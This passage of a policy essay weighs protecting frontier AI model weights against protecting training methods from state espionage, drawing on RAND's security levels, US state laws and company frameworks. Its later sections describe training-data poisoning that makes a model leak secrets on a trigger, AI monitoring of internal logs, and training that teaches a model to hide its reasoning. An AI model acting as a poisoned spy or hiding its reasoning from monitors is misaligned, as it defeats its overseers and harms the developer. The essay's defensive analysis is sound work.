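Aschenbrenner, who would protect methods first, thought companies could tighten security in stages. In Situational Awareness, he wrote that China probably did not yet take AGI seriously, so companies only had to stay ahead of the spies they faced at the time. They could begin with the ordinary precautions of a secretive hedge fund. By the last stage, researchers would work only in rooms built for handling secret intelligence, several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency would regularly try to break in. Working in stages saves money, but it requires a company to judge how hard China is trying, which is difficult because the best spies leave few signs.

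If the main worry is theft of an automated researcher's weights, building secure data centres has to come first. Aschenbrenner insisted that data centres running such a model need the same protection as those training it. This is expensive for a company that serves customers from many sites. It could run its newest model only in a few hardened centres and serve older models from the rest, but then it would have fewer chips for the research it most wants to speed up.

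Money alone may not be enough to protect the weights. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably steal them if that were its top priority, and that getting the risk below 10 percent would more or less take a government project. If a company builds an automated researcher before its security is ready, it can use the model and probably lose it to spies, or wait and perhaps lose its lead. Forecasters now expect an automated researcher as early as 2027, and Dean forecasts that going from security level 3 to level 5 would take about a year with a lot of government help.

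People who put chips first leave most of the work to governments. The companies' part is to limit who can use their models, which makes distillation harder. The strongest limit is to hold a model back. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed its newest model to develop better protections against its use for unauthorised hacking. The delay is meant to stop misuse by customers, but it also prevents Chinese companies from distilling the model for six weeks. A spy who stole the model during that time would have something that nobody can buy.

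The three orders of priority conflict less than the debate over them suggests. Customs officers can look for smuggled chips without taking up researchers' time, and a company can compartmentalize its secrets while the government enforces export controls. The conflict is sharper inside a company, where every extra approval slows someone down.

### Level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets because it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. They leave each company to judge what its secrets are worth and don't recommend any particular combination of levels.

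Protecting the weights first makes sense if a developer used mostly published techniques to train a model that is very good at hacking, because the weights are then the main thing worth stealing. It also makes sense if the most likely thief is North Korea or a criminal group, which could use a stolen hacking model immediately but could do little with a training recipe. And if rivals will discover a method within weeks anyway, there is little point in rebuilding the office to protect it.

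Protecting algorithmic secrets only to level 2 is a poor choice for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with China as the likely thief. Chinese laboratories can use stolen methods, and by the earlier estimates a steady leak of them helps about as much as one theft of weights, even when models triple the speed of research. RAND counts a dishonest employee as a level 3 threat, so such a person would probably succeed against a company that stops at level 2. Weak protection of secrets could also make the weights easier to steal. Internal documents may explain where the weights are and how staff access them, and stolen code for running the model would save the thief a good deal of work.

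Moving secrets from level 2 to level 3 is probably the best tradeoff on RAND's scale, because it adds formal compartments and staff checks without the intrusions of level 4. A leading company that can't tolerate level 4 for everything could use level 4 for the weights, level 3 for most methods, and stricter rules for the few methods that a rival would need years to find.

Stricter rules for particular methods are harder to apply than they sound. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to match defences to types of secret because the same method may exist in several forms, each of which can leak differently. A company that secures the code for a method protects very little if the method's inventors can talk freely about it at conferences.

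The reverse combination, level 4 for secrets and level 2 for weights, isn't really possible because RAND's levels for secrets build on its levels for weights. Anyone who prioritizes secrets must therefore still pay for most of the security that weights need.

### What the laws require

American state law covers weights only lightly. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and one of the ten subjects it must cover is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". This presumably includes the weights of models already on sale, as long as the company has not published those weights. The ten subjects do not include the protection of training methods.

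The law requires a company to describe its security practices, follow them and make no materially false statement about following them, but it does not require any particular level of security. This usefully makes the promises in a company's framework legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little.

A successful theft of weights might go unreported. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other kinds of incident involve catastrophic harm or a model that escapes or deceives its developer. If a Chinese spy copied the best American model and the Chinese government quietly used it for research, the theft would not meet any of these definitions.

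New York's RAISE Act has the same clause on weights and the same definition of an incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires somewhat more detail in the framework and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed this version on 27 March. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as a move towards California's approach.

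AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of these two laws and a third in Illinois, defends transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a list of security products into law, but a legislature could still name the kind of attacker a company must be able to stop and let the company decide how, much as RAND's levels do. Illinois goes further than the other two states on audits. Morrison Foerster reported in July that large developers there will need independent ones every year from 2028, so an outsider will at least check whether each company keeps its promises.

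The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to naming the attacker. Companies that sign it must say whom their security is meant to stop, including insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others they expect, but each company decides whether it expects a foreign intelligence service.

### What the companies promise

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets a higher standard for the industry than for the company itself. For AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, it recommends that every developer be able to make a strong case that stolen weights would not help anyone, even a team backed by a leading state, cause a catastrophe. It says this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". That looks too low, because an automated AI researcher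 would very likely be a top priority for a leading state, and only SL5 is meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations.

Anthropic does not promise to reach level 4 regardless of what its competitors do. It cites a collective action problem: if one developer pauses development to build defences and the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Its own plan for this stage includes ambitious research projects on new kinds of security.

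The stage may not be far off. One of the policy's tests is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the increase. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was close to that threshold, although it had a wide range and came mainly from well-defined tasks.

The policy mentions the theft of weights at several thresholds, and treats training methods as details the company may remove from published reports. It also recommends compartments to stop AI models and employees from doing harm. These compartments would also help keep methods from spies, so a company that built them for safety would get, at little extra cost, some of the protection Aschenbrenner wanted.

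An international agreement could reduce how much security developers need. Anthropic writes that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If American and Chinese companies all followed the same enforceable rules, a theft between them would be less dangerous. The victim would still lose its lead, so an agreement would do little to reassure anyone who sees AI mainly as a race.

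Google DeepMind and OpenAI also tie security to what a model can do. Situational Awareness pointed out that in 2024 Google DeepMind put itself at level 0 on its own scale, which ran to 4. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended roughly RAND's level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that automate it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses its own categories, "High" and "Critical", instead of RAND's levels. An earlier version, from December 2023, mentioned restricting access to algorithmic secrets as well as weights, which is unusual in such documents.

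The laws and company policies emphasize weights largely because they deal mostly with catastrophes, such as a terrorist with a stolen model. A stolen training method rarely makes anyone dangerous immediately, but it can still reduce the United States' lead.

### Whether a 10 percent slowdown is worth bearing

Aschenbrenner accepted that strong security would slow American companies down, but argued that this was in the national interest even though no company would want it. If security slows research by 10 percent, a company that accepts the delay alone may fall behind its American competitors. If they all accept it, their ranking stays the same and the country protects its methods. He thought it was clearly better for American companies to work at 90 percent speed and keep the results secret than to work at full speed and have everything "instantly stolen".

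His comparison is too generous to security. No set of defences keeps everything in, and no spy delivers everything instantly. The growth rates used earlier, 3-fold a year for methods and 5-fold for computing power, give a more realistic one:

| What slows by 10 percent | Lead lost per year | Time until the cost exceeds the benefit of stopping a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Work on methods only | About half a month | Two to six years |
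| All progress | 1.2 months | Ten months to two and a half years |

The last column assumes that security completely stops a steady leak and so preserves the one to three months of lead estimated earlier. If security stops only half of the leak, the times in that column halve. But a rival that gets its methods largely by following the leader will also slow down when the leader does, so slowing down for security reduces the lead by less than the table implies.

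The slowdown therefore looks worth accepting if it mainly affects work on methods, or if AI will soon do most of the research and the company has to endure the slowdown for only a year or two. It looks much worse if it is permanent and slows everything.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found their experts divided over the same trade-off. Both sides mostly accepted that strong security was necessary and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost in a particular company. That depends on what the company's secrets are worth to a rival, so more studies of physical and network security won't settle the disagreement.

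Aschenbrenner's argument about incentives is more convincing. Suppose three American companies have found the same method, and each has a 50 percent chance of keeping it from China for a year. The chance that all three succeed is 12.5 percent. If one company raises its own chance to 90 percent, the combined chance rises only to 22.5 percent, and that company alone has to work more slowly. If all three do the same, the combined chance rises to 73 percent. This is a strong argument for a common rule, and it applies equally to weights when several companies have models of similar quality.

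Companies sometimes accept costs that their competitors avoid. In May 2025 Anthropic began to introduce stronger protections for its weights before its policy required them. Its pause on general release is a more visible example (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a delayed release costs sales and doesn't necessarily slow research inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the pause, Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, so Anthropic evidently wants rules for other developers even though it acted alone.

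Aschenbrenner also argued that companies would lose much less time if they tightened security gradually than if they had to do it all at once. He expected the government to demand extreme security sooner or later. His argument depends on that prediction but is otherwise plausible, because researchers need time to change how they work and engineers need time to find out which rules make the work impossible.

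### What secrecy costs safety research and the public

Strict security could slow safety research more than any other kind of research. Much safety research consists of giving the newest model difficult or tempting tasks and watching how it misbehaves, so many people need access to that model. Researchers who study a model's internal workings may also want to export large amounts of data, and a company would have to block those exports if a thief could use the data to reconstruct the weights. Some researchers would wait for approvals, and others would have to do without their best AI assistants because nobody yet trusted those models in a secure area.

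Safety work on a model does not make a stolen copy safe, because a thief can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and has no reason to keep the company's monitoring. Weight security also helps contain the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own AI. And if security preserves more of a developer's lead, the developer can use more of that time for safety work.

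This reply is much weaker for methods, because some of them make models both safer and more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which RAND cites as a secret that would have been valuable to steal. Researchers including Amodei published it in 2017, and it became a standard way to make language models behave well. If they had kept it secret, their employers might have gained a longer lead, but other companies' models would probably have been harder to control.

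Companies could publish methods that mainly improve safety and guard those that mainly improve capability. They would have to decide how to classify each method, and they have a commercial reason to classify doubtful cases as capability methods.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice danger. California lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity. The developer must explain each redaction as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law. Each exception is reasonable on its own, but together they give a company considerable room to hide an embarrassing result. Anthropic's deletions from METR's assessment are a recent example of the difficulty.

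Confidential review is a partial answer. An outsider who tests whether a model can plan a cyberattack needs access to the model but doesn't usually need to know how the company trained it cheaply. A few reviewers also add little risk. At Dean's starting rate of one spy in 200 people, a secret that 100 employees know has a 39 percent chance of reaching at least one spy, and adding five reviewers raises this to 41 percent.

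Sometimes, though, the danger is in the training method. If a company rewarded a model in a way that taught it to hide its reasoning, a reviewer who saw only the finished model could easily miss the problem. The reviewer therefore needs to see the training method, and the public has to trust the reviewer's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

Employees who report problems are another safeguard, and strict security can weaken it. RAND's measures for securing secrets include whistleblower protection at level 2 and company review of staff publications at level 4. A company that reviewed publications but did not protect whistleblowers could easily conceal its own mistakes.

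### How automated research changes the choice

Automated research should make secrets cheaper to protect from human spies. If Dean is right that AI will cut the number of people who know a leading company's methods from about 2,000 to 100, the company will have to vet and restrict the travel of far fewer people. A company that expects this within two years might spend its money on secure servers instead of imposing level 4 on its whole research staff. That would leave the methods its staff invent in the meantime at greater risk of theft.

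AI agents are in some ways easier to compartmentalise than people. A company can give an agent only the files for one task and erase its working memory afterwards, whereas employees remember what they read and may discuss it outside work. But an agent that sees only a tenth of the company's results may repeat experiments that another team has already tried. Companies will be tempted to let agents read everything, but such broad access is also what makes an overly helpful coding assistant dangerous.

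An attacker might also use the agents to spy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how someone could slip poisoned examples into a model's training data so that the model gathers or sends out secrets when it meets a particular trigger. From level 4 up, they rule out AI coding assistants that run on someone else's computers. This rule is a small burden for a company that makes its own assistant, but it doesn't help if that company's own model is poisoned.

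Anthropic's monitoring plan has a similar difficulty. Its policy calls for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This could catch an insider whom no manager would notice. It would also put a record of much of the company's research in one place, including the failed experiments that a rival would most like to avoid repeating. The logs would therefore need about the same protection as the weights. The AI that reads them would have to run on isolated servers, and only its warnings could be allowed out.

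Automated research may also put a company's secret methods inside its models. A company that wants AI to do its research has a strong reason to train a model on internal code and results, which the model may then be able to explain. RAND's level 2 already includes controls on this use of secrets. If the company trains on them anyway, a thief who gets the weights may also get many of the methods, and any employee who can question the model may be able to extract them. Protecting weights at level 4 and secrets at level 2 would then make little sense, because the company would have to guard the model's answers as carefully as its weights.
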